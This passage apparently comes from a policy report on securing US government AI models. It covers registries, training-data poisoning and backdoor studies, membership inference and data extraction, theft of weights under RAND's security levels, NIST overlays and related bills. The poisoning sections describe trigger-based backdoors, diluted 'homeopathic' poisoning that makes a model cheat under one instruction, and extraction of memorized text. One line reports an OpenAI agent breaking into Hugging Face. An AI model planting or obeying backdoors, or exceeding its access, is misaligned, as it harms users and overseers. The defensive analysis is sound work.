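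Agencies also need a way to withdraw a bad version, since its signature will remain valid. The NSA and its partners recommend a registry of verified model versions. If the VA found a serious flaw in its benefits model, it could mark that version as withdrawn in the registry, and other agencies' software would stop loading it after the next registry check. The VA should keep a locked copy for investigators.

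The registry should also record which existing models each model was built from. The Medicare agency might have adapted the VA's model, and the adapted copy would have different hashes and a different signature. Without a record linking the two, the VA could withdraw its model because of a flaw while the Medicare agency kept using a copy with the same flaw.

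## Training data: tampering, leakage and the 2025 data security guidance

A model can carry a valid signature and still be unsafe because someone tampered with its training data. It can also reveal what was in that data, which matters most when an agency publishes the weights. In May 2025, CISA, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which deals mainly with tampering. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal agencies to review the guidance, so it is advisory.

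### The May 2025 guidance and its Australian companion

The agencies describe three risks:

- Data supply chain: an organization takes in data that someone else collected, with errors or malicious content already in it, or fails to protect the data afterward.
- Maliciously modified data: an attacker poisons the data. The agencies also discuss accidental problems here, such as duplicates and missing descriptions.
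- Data drift: the data a model receives in use gradually becomes unlike its training data. A supplier might switch from miles to kilometers, for example.

Suppose the VA keeps a database of patient records for training models. Under the guidance, it would log the data's origin and every later change in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. It would hash and sign the original data, and anyone who revised the data would sign the new version. Before each training run, the VA would check the database's certificate. If the check failed, it would stop the training and audit the whole database. It would also encrypt the data, sort it by sensitivity, limit access accordingly, and securely erase drives before reusing or discarding them.

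Most of this is ordinary security, which NIST's catalogue of controls already covers. The ledger and the rule about stopping a training run are more specific to AI. The advice on deletion covers drives but not models. If the VA erased a patient's record after training, the model might still contain parts of it.

Someone following the agencies' advice on telling drift from an attack could miss a backdoor, which might not change a model's ordinary performance at all. The agencies suggest that slow changes in performance probably mean drift, while abrupt ones point to an attack.

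TechInformed covered the allied paper on AI supply chains when the NSA posted it, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first issued it in October 2025. The Centre expanded it in March 2026 with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). CISA is not among the listed partners.

The Australian paper also recommends that organizations quarantine outside data on an isolated system and test it before moving it to internal storage. They should also ask suppliers for an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components, including the sources of its training data. For higher-risk systems, they can train several models on different parts of the data and investigate if one behaves differently from the rest.

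### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers had assumed so, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text.

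Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This test is more relevant to most agencies, which are more likely to adapt an existing model than to build one from scratch.

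The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study is still good evidence that a dataset's size does not protect it from tampering, but because of these limits, the figure of 250 is not a safety threshold.

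In the May 2025 guidance, the agencies suggest that if there are few poisoned samples, adding clean data can "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. This advice looks doubtful because Souly and colleagues added very large amounts of clean data and the backdoors still worked.

People are already deliberately putting bad data on the web. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against the programs that collect training data. One service, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes. About two-thirds of its code samples had defects, but 93.6% passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters mostly checked format, not whether the code was correct.

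Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. One of the documents had reached a finished training dataset. They did not show that the documents had harmed any model, and random mistakes are less dangerous than a planned backdoor. Still, an agency that trains on web data cannot assume that the usual filters will remove poisoned data.

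### When clean data makes poison stronger

Diluting poisoned training data with ordinary data can make the poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and in English for everyone else.

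This is probably because the name and the number task always appeared together in the poisoned lists, so the model could connect the German with the task instead of the name, and the task never came up in normal conversation. The clean lists had the same task without the hidden influence of German, which made the name a better explanation for the German.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the share of the behavior that the model picks up:

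L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0 when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 when they match it exactly. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to connect the behavior with the task and with the trigger.

If a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the similarity between 76% and the measured 72% is not independent evidence for the formula.

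The effect also occurred with harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model solely on examples in which a model cheated on its tasks under an unusual instruction. The trained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that instruction. The figure rose to 15.7% when only a fifth of the training examples were poisoned. Under a normal instruction, the rate of such answers barely changed.

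An agency could easily miss such a problem. Suppose the VA trains a test model on one clinic's records, finds nothing wrong, and then combines those records with similar ones from other clinics. If the first clinic's records contain poison and share a distinctive heading, that heading could become the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before combining data, but they have not tested this. The VA should therefore test the final model as well as each batch, and include each clinic's usual headings in its test prompts.

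In these experiments, Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and a simple image classifier, with poison they had built themselves. They did not study training from scratch on large datasets. Their results show that a batch can pass every check and still cause harm later, but not that clean data usually makes poison worse.

### Links that change after the check

Large image datasets are often lists of links with captions, because storing and redistributing the pictures would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. An agency can hash and sign such a list to prove that nobody has changed the links, but the owner of a website can still replace the picture that a link points to.

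*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images. Some links in popular datasets led to websites whose domain names had expired, so anyone could buy the names and supply new images. The May 2025 guidance calls this attack split-view poisoning, because the person who collected the links and the person who later downloads the data see different things.

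The solution is to hash each image when adding it to the list and reject any download that does not match. However, this also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images five years after its release. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a hash check would have rejected more than 60% of the images still available.

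An agency can avoid this loss by keeping its own copy of the files. This should be practical for much government data, such as NASA's images of the Sun, where copyright is rarely an obstacle.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that hashes don't help if the data was already bad when it was hashed. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can insert false text just before a page is copied, leaving editors no time to remove it. A hash of that copy would show only that the false text hadn't changed since it was hashed. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way if nothing else had stopped them. The May 2025 guidance recommends copying pages in a random order, or holding edits for review before they enter the copy.

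### Finding out who was in the data

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in a model's training set. The attack can be harmful even if the model never repeats the record. If the VA trained a model only on patients with an addiction, confirming that someone's record was in the training set would reveal the diagnosis.

The attack works because models usually predict text from their training data a little better than similar text they were not trained on. In the strongest versions, the attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

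Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well membership inference works. Under typical training conditions, the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But when they trained a model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. This matters to agencies because developers who fine-tune a model on a small dataset often go through it several times.

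An average score can hide the cases that matter most. Attackers care about the true positive rate, the share of people in the training set whom the attack correctly identifies as members, and the false positive rate, the share of other people it wrongly identifies as members. In one test in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), the best attack on a 70-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on clinical text had a true positive rate of 12.2% at a false positive rate of 1%.

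If an attacker has health records for 100,000 people and uses an equally good attack on a VA model, the value of the result depends on how many of those people were in the training set.

| | 10,000 people in the training set | 1,000 people in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 1,220 | 122 |
| Wrongly identified | 900 | 990 |
| Chance that an identified person was in the set | 58% | 11% |

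In the first case, more than half of the attacker's guesses are right. In the second, almost nine out of ten are wrong, although a person the attacker identifies is still 11 times as likely as a random person to have been in the training set. Wrong guesses can also do harm, for example if an employer believes them.

An attacker must already have a person's record, or much of it, to run a membership inference test. The test is therefore more useful to an insurer or a thief with stolen files than to a stranger who knows only a name.

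### Extracting what a model has memorized

An attacker who does not have the training records can try to make the model repeat them. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, where the weights contain a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce it. Models memorize only part of their training data, and attackers cannot extract everything a model has memorized.

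In some cases, though, they can extract a lot. Cooper and other researchers got Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening passage.

Researchers disagree about how much some other models have memorized. One study reported recovering up to 85–90% of certain books from fine-tuned models, but Cooper criticizes it for counting matches as short as five words. The usual standard is a match of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 37 words. The study's prompts were also detailed summaries of the passages, so they could have revealed some of the wording.

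Agencies should not use that standard as a privacy limit. A match of 37 words is strong evidence that the model did not produce the text by chance, but a Social Security number has only nine digits and a diagnosis can be a single word. To test for short leaks, an agency should run the same prompts for people whose records it left out of the training set. If the model gives the right diagnosis just as often for them, it is probably drawing on general medical knowledge.

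Membership inference and extraction tests can also produce different results for the same model. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two, so a model that passes one test still needs the other.

### Why publishing weights can mean publishing data

When an agency runs a model as a service, it can limit the number of questions, record them and block suspicious users. None of these controls apply to an attacker who downloads the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that an attacker can also directly control how an open-weight model chooses each word. The attacker can also keep trying as methods improve.

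The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has treated some model weights much like the data used to train them. It requires researchers to get approval before using certain human genetic data. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classifies the weights of a generative model trained on this data as "Data Derivatives". NIH's 2025 summary of the notice says researchers may not share such models.

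Researchers also may not keep the models after the project ends, which closes the gap in the May 2025 guidance on deletion. In its request for information, NIH called the restriction a temporary pause and asked the public how researchers could keep and share these models safely. It is unclear whether the pause is still in force.

NIH is stricter than OMB, which says agencies should not assume a model carries the same privacy risk as its training data. Both positions are reasonable. Genetic data identifies people and their relatives for life, so it makes sense to withhold a model trained on it until someone shows that the model is safe. A model trained on satellite images does not need the same treatment.

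### What to test first

For a model trained on health records, an agency could begin with the six tests in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* by Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025). They tried the tests on a model trained on coded hospital records without names. The sensitivity test is the most useful one to start with. Testers give the model part of a patient's record, remove anything directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and see whether the model still predicts that diagnosis.

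The model's predictions were close to guesswork when it received only a patient's age, but they improved with the first 50 codes from a record. It then confidently predicted a mental health diagnosis for 202 patients, of whom 72% had one, but it missed almost nine out of ten patients with such a diagnosis.

A correct prediction does not prove that the model memorized a patient. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a laboratory result that often accompanies the infection, much as a doctor might. In another, which Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged for further testing, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little except a history of falls.

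They then change a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and run the test again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorized that patient. If the model predicts the same thing for patients of similar ages, it has more likely learned a general pattern.

The VA should start with the patients easiest to identify, such as those with rare diagnoses or those over 85, because average results can look reassuring while a few unusual patients remain exposed. Tonekaboni and colleagues found only weak signs of leakage overall, but two rare diagnoses needed closer examination.

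These tests assume that an attacker can only send prompts to the model, so passing them is reasonable evidence that it is safe to share access through a controlled service, but not enough to justify publishing the weights. Before publication, the VA should also give testers the weights and see what they can extract.

### Removing identifiers, adding noise or withholding the model

Removing names, addresses and identification numbers before training takes relatively little effort and usually does little harm to accuracy. A model cannot repeat a name that was not in its training data, but a rare disease, an unusual age and a series of hospital visits may still identify someone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly says that such methods do not prevent extraction but can reduce the damage. Every agency that trains models on personal records should take this step, but few should rely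 on it alone.

In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Here e is about 2.72, and ε is a privacy budget that the developer chooses in advance. Developers usually meet this limit by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. If the false positive rate is 1%, the true positive rate cannot exceed e^ε percent. An attack can then identify at most 2.7% of the people in the training set when ε = 1, and about 20% when ε = 3. To rule out the 12.2% rate in the clinical example, the developer would need an ε below 2.5. The versions of the guarantee that developers use for large models usually add a very small allowance to these limits.

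The noise makes the model less accurate. It tends to hide rare patterns first, so the model may become less useful for patients with unusual diseases, who also have the most to lose from a leak. Training also takes more computing power. The developer must apply the limit per patient, not per document, or someone with 40 hospital visits would get much weaker protection. An agency cannot add this guarantee to a finished model without retraining it.

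Withholding the weights is the safest choice when tests find leakage or the records are extremely sensitive. M-25-21 allows this where sharing would create an identifiable privacy risk. The agency can still share the code, and perhaps artificial records for testing it, but other agencies cannot use the trained model and outside researchers cannot examine it.

As a compromise, the agency could keep the weights on its own server and let others send questions. This is also imperfect, since researchers extracted training text from earlier versions of ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts. The VA would need to limit and monitor the questions. It would also need to protect the server well, because anyone who stole the weights could attack them without those limits.

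## Weights that should not be public: theft, security levels and NIST's AI controls

When an agency uses one of M-25-21's exceptions to withhold a model, it becomes responsible for protecting the weights from theft. The protection a model needs depends largely on who would want to steal it. The research organization RAND has published a scale of security levels based on the attacker, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. NIST is also writing AI controls, but they are still at an early stage.

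### Which models are worth stealing

Many government models would be of little use to a thief. If someone copied a model that sorts public comments by topic, the agency would lose almost nothing.

A model trained on sensitive records, such as a VA model trained on patient files, is different because the thief may want to extract the records.

The weights of a fraud-detection model are valuable to the people it is meant to catch. Suppose the Medicare agency uses such a model to pick out suspicious insurance claims. A criminal who had the weights could test thousands of false claims at home and submit only those that the model scores as normal. Otherwise, the criminal could only submit false claims and see which ones Medicare pays, which is slow and leaves evidence. An intruder could likewise use the weights of a model that detects attacks on a government network to find attacks it would miss.

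Other models are dangerous because of what they can do. A model that helps government scientists find software flaws or study deadly viruses could also help an attacker, who could weaken any safeguards by training the model further.

### Why an agency cannot undo a theft

A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so the agency may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it cannot find and delete every copy. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) cites permanent leaks of models from Meta and Mistral. RAND considers at least one of the two to have been among the best models available when it leaked.

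Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4, but less than half a cent for it to process about 750 words.

An agency can sometimes limit the damage from stolen weights by retraining its model. For example, the Medicare agency could retrain its fraud model on new cases, which would gradually make the stolen copy a worse guide to which claims get through. But retraining doesn't remove patient records or a dangerous ability from the thief's copy.

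### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then worked out which protections would be needed against each class. Each security level (SL) includes all the controls from the levels below it.

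| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target they can find | Restricted access, access logs, multi-factor authentication, software updates |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
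| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated devices, software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

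Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, so even the machine's administrator should not be able to read them. In 2024, the experts widely agreed that it was a promising next step, but RAND considered it too immature for everyday use.

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker who gets past one layer faces another that does not share its weakness. But extra spending on one kind of defense does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, an encrypted server in a guarded building will not protect a model if a researcher has left a second copy on a laptop.

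RAND's first four security levels each require, among other things, reaching a particular stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, a guide to building networks that check every request for access, even from inside the organization. SL1 requires the lowest stage, "Traditional", and SL4 requires the highest, "Optimal". An agency that has assessed itself against CISA's model therefore has a rough idea of where it stands on that part of RAND's scale.

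The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

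RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its study covers only theft and leaves out tampering and outages, so an agency could follow the lists closely and still train its model on poisoned data.

### How others have developed the scale

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended its approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and sets out another five security levels. An organization can keep its weights in one well-guarded place, but RAND points out that insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. This matters to an agency that withholds a model's weights but publishes its code, because a criminal who learns from the code which features of a claim the fraud model examines may be able to evade it without the weights.

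Other work has concentrated on SL5, the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn RAND's description of SL5 into requirements for data centers that develop leading AI models. An essay from IFP, a policy research group, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve it, and that organizations would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

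### Placing agency models on the scale

RAND wrote for companies that develop the most advanced models, so its advice does not always suit an agency. For example, SL4 limits how fast data can leave, which protects large models better than small ones. If an agency capped the flow at 100 megabytes an hour, which is plenty for written answers, a thief would need more than two years to remove a 2-terabyte model but only 18 hours to remove one the size of Surya. Small models therefore need stronger limits on who can reach the file.

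If the VA trained its model for answering questions about benefit rules only on published material, SL2 seems sufficient, because few skilled attackers would make a special effort to steal it. The VA would already need many of the SL2 controls to get its server authorized. Most of the remaining work would be keeping the weights off laptops and tracking each copy, including the one the VA gave to the Medicare agency. This would take staff time but probably no special hardware.

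The Medicare fraud model belongs at SL3 because a fraud ring could afford to bribe an employee. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, data scientists would use the model through a restricted program and could not open the weights file directly. A second person would have to approve sensitive actions. These rules would also help against careless insiders, like the contractor who copied CISA's files to a personal GitHub account.

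At the other extreme, suppose a national laboratory trained a model on nuclear weapons designs. Foreign states would treat it as a top target, so it would need SL5. The laboratory would have to pay for an isolated network, guards, specially checked hardware and a team that searches for unknown software flaws. Work would also take longer because, for example, an engineer could not just plug in a laptop to diagnose a failure.

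RAND gives no dollar figures for the levels, but it says cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next, and some SL5 measures could take years to put in place. Applying SL5 to the VA's benefits model would waste money and make the model almost impossible to share. The laboratory has one advantage over an AI company, because RAND considered SL5 especially hard for models that must serve customers online, whereas a few dozen weapons scientists could travel to a secure room.

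Federal impact levels rate a system by how much harm a failure would cause, while RAND starts from who is likely to attack. The Medicare agency might reasonably rate a leak of its fraud model as moderate harm, because it could retrain the model. It would then start with the moderate set of NIST controls, even though determined criminals would have a strong reason to steal the weights. An agency should consider both the potential harm and the likely attackers before it chooses its controls.

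### What NIST's overlays would add

NIST's overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI, owe their new name to an executive order of September 29, 2026. The order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project still covers quite ordinary systems. NIST plans overlays for five uses:

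- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts equipment failures
- using a single AI agent, which can take actions with little supervision
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI models

Only the overlay for predictive AI has substantial public text. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of it in January, with sample controls and two examples: maintaining equipment and screening job applicants. Surya and the Medicare fraud model would both count as predictive AI.

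Several of the sample controls would help protect weights. The control on least privilege would have an agency give each person and program only the access it needs. NIST suggests giving each training process and monitoring program its own identity and limiting automated accounts to specific datasets and model files. An intruder who took over the program that monitors the fraud model's accuracy might then be unable to copy the model's weights. NIST also proposes to include controls on stored information, provenance, penetration testing and unauthorized changes.

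Another sample control, on preventing exfiltration (the removal of data from a system), is not in the moderate set that many agency systems use, so the overlay would add something new. But NIST's explanation is mostly about attackers who learn about a model or its training data by using the model, not those who copy the file. NIST also assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary security measures may prevent it. This is doubtful for weights, because a copy taken from the training machine on the last day of training is nearly as useful as the finished model.

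The outline assumes that an agency has already put the moderate controls in place, though NIST asked for comments on that assumption. Starting from those controls suits the VA's benefits model reasonably well, but a weapons laboratory would have to start from much stricter requirements.

The work is behind schedule. NIST originally aimed to release a first draft for public comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to April–June 2026. In late October, the project page still listed nothing newer than the outline.

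| Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure development practices for generative AI (SP 800-218A) | Final since July 2024 |
| Catalogue of attacks on AI (AI 100-2) | Final since March 2025; draft of a new edition released in November 2026 |
| Overview of the overlays | Annotated outline |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Annotated outline |
| Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents | Planned, with no draft listed |

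NIST (2026) is taking comments on the new catalogue of attacks until December 18. The catalogue focuses on AI agents and is meant to give people a common vocabulary for attacks and defenses, so it will not cover how an agency should run a repository.

The overlay for developers is likely to be the most useful one for government repositories. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, this overlay would connect the controls in SP 800-53 to the model files that the 2024 development practices identify as critical for security. An agency could then look up which controls apply to a weights file. But NIST scheduled this overlay after those for predictive and generative AI, and plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

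The overlays will be optional even when final, but an agency's authorizing official could require them before approving a repository, and assessors could test them as they do other controls.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission shows how hard it can be to decide which models to share and which to protect. President Trump created the mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to build an AI platform across the department's 17 national laboratories. Power Magazine reports that the department had signed agreements with 24 organizations by December 18.

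The laboratories' research ranges from battery materials to nuclear weapons. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) describes plans to train the platform's AI on the laboratories' own datasets. The American Science Cloud, a shared service, will connect models, data and supercomputers across the laboratories, according to *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (GovCIO Media & Research).

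The platform will run on both "open and classified systems", according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. "Open" probably means unclassified here, so the public may not be able to download every model on an open system. A laboratory might publish the weights of a model trained on published battery research, share a second model only with partner companies, and keep a third on a classified network.

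Problems arise when models move between these systems. Scientists could copy the public battery model onto a classified network and train it further on secret data. The new weights might reveal some of the secrets, so the laboratory could not send them back without a careful review. A House intelligence bill from the U.S. Congress (2025) contained a section on harmonizing agencies' policies for training models on classified data, so agencies may not have had a common approach at the time.

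The Genesis Mission's published security requirements are fairly general. The executive order requires the Energy Department to run the platform in line with classification rules, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. GovWin IQ's *Genesis Mission Launched to Address Scientific Challenges* calls the planned platform "closed-loop", which suggests that outsiders would not have free access, but this is not a precise security term.

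One project has more specific requirements. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the mission, including one to use AI to prepare safety analyses and plan work at its facilities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), this would require a library of regulations with a record of provenance, tests of the AI's output, strong access controls and complete audit logs. These requirements apply to the documents and data that the AI would use, but don't specify who may copy the weights.

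That question is important because the platform is federated, meaning that it links systems at many sites without merging them. If ten laboratories hold copies of the same restricted model, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. The department could require every site to meet the same security level before it receives the weights, or keep the weights at one site and let the other sites send queries to the model there.

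### Bills that give the work to other agencies

Congress has mostly turned to agencies other than CISA for work on weight security. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would direct the NSA to write an AI security playbook. House members introduced it in June 2025, and Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version that November. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* lists the theft of weights, insider threats and cyberespionage among the subjects the playbook would cover.

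Neither version appears to have passed on its own, but Congress included much the same task in the annual defense law, enacted on December 18, 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the NSA must identify vulnerabilities, work with outside organizations, and develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states.

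It is unclear whether the NSA has finished this guidance. The law allows it to publish the guidance in classified or unclassified form. That choice could matter a great deal to civilian agencies, because developers at the Medicare agency, for example, could not use classified guidance without the clearance to read it. The law also addresses only threats from foreign states, while many agencies face others, such as fraud rings.

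An executive order of June 2, 2026, also directs agencies to quickly develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI systems, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A fraud-detection or solar-forecasting model might not count as advanced AI, even if an agency has good reason to protect it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, Cybersecurity Dive reports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would review the measures that protect AI model weights. It is unclear whether the review would cover weights that agencies hold or only those of private companies. GAO could find weak protection and recommend changes, but it could not set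 binding rules for agencies. CISA's role would include awarding grants to secure widely used open source software, according to FedScoop.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require large AI developers to publish reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It does not seem to include the GAO review. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, was seeking a September committee vote and new language on containing AI systems, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The request followed the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. As of early December, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the wider draft appears to have become law.

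## A CISA-written baseline that was withdrawn: the secure software attestation form

CISA has written a government-wide security baseline before. From 2024 until January 2026, agencies had to obtain a signed statement from most companies that sold them software, affirming that the company followed a list of secure practices. CISA wrote the list, and OMB imposed the requirement and later withdrew it.

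### From SolarWinds to a form

In February 2020, hackers began inserting hidden code into Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The code reached customers in ordinary updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024), and the hackers used the code to break into federal agencies. Checking that the updates came from SolarWinds would not have stopped the attack, because the company had issued them itself.

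President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to write guidance on secure software development and OMB to make agencies comply with it. In September 2022, OMB issued memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), which allowed agencies to use outside software only if its producer attested to following NIST's guidance. The memorandum gave CISA 120 days to draft a "common form" for these attestations. However, the duty to collect them rested on OMB's legal power to set security standards, and CISA could not punish an agency that ignored it.

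CISA published the first draft of the form in April 2023, about three months late. It received 110 comments and issued a revised draft that November, described in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023). The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, still had several objections. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, while the coalition's *Coalition Submits Comments to CISA on Software Attestation Form* put the figure at 200 to 1,000 hours per product. CISA was probably counting only the time to fill in the form, while the coalition included the time to find out whether every development team does what the form describes, which could take months.

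CISA made some concessions in the final form. The revised draft required a chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, while the final version let the chief executive delegate signing to an employee with authority to bind the company, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. CISA also softened the requirement to keep provenance records, applying it only "to the greatest extent feasible". CISA and OMB released the form on March 11, 2024, according to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024). Agencies then had three months to collect attestations for critical software and six months for other software.

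### What suppliers affirmed

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) set out four groups of practices:

- The supplier develops and builds software in secure environments. It separates these systems from one another, requires multi-factor authentication, logs access, encrypts sensitive data such as credentials, and monitors for attacks.
- It makes a good-faith effort to check its own code and other people's components with automated tools.
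- It keeps provenance records for both.
- It looks for security flaws before each release, has a process for dealing with them, and accepts reports from outsiders.

These practices came from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which covers preparing an organization, protecting its software, producing secure software and responding to flaws. An appendix to the form matches each practice to numbered SSDF tasks. For example, the line on multi-factor authentication corresponds to two tasks about securing development systems and programmers' computers.

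The SSDF was an awkward basis for a pass-or-fail statement. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software transparency, called it "a solid tool" but one "not designed for compliance or measurement", Cybersecurity Dive reports. The form had the same problem, because phrases such as "reasonable steps" and "to the extent practicable" let very different companies sign the same statement truthfully.

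A company that could not affirm every practice had to name the gaps, submit a plan for closing them and describe its other protections. Under the 2023 revision, M-23-16, an agency that accepted the plan also had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software (Young's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18*). CISA estimated that 16,688 producers would file attestations and that 14,105 would write a plan, which suggests it expected most producers to fall short on at least one practice.

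### Who checked the answers

Usually nobody outside the company checked the claims on its attestation form. An agency could demand an independent assessment of critical software, and a supplier could submit one instead of a signature. Otherwise the agency collected the form and relied on it.

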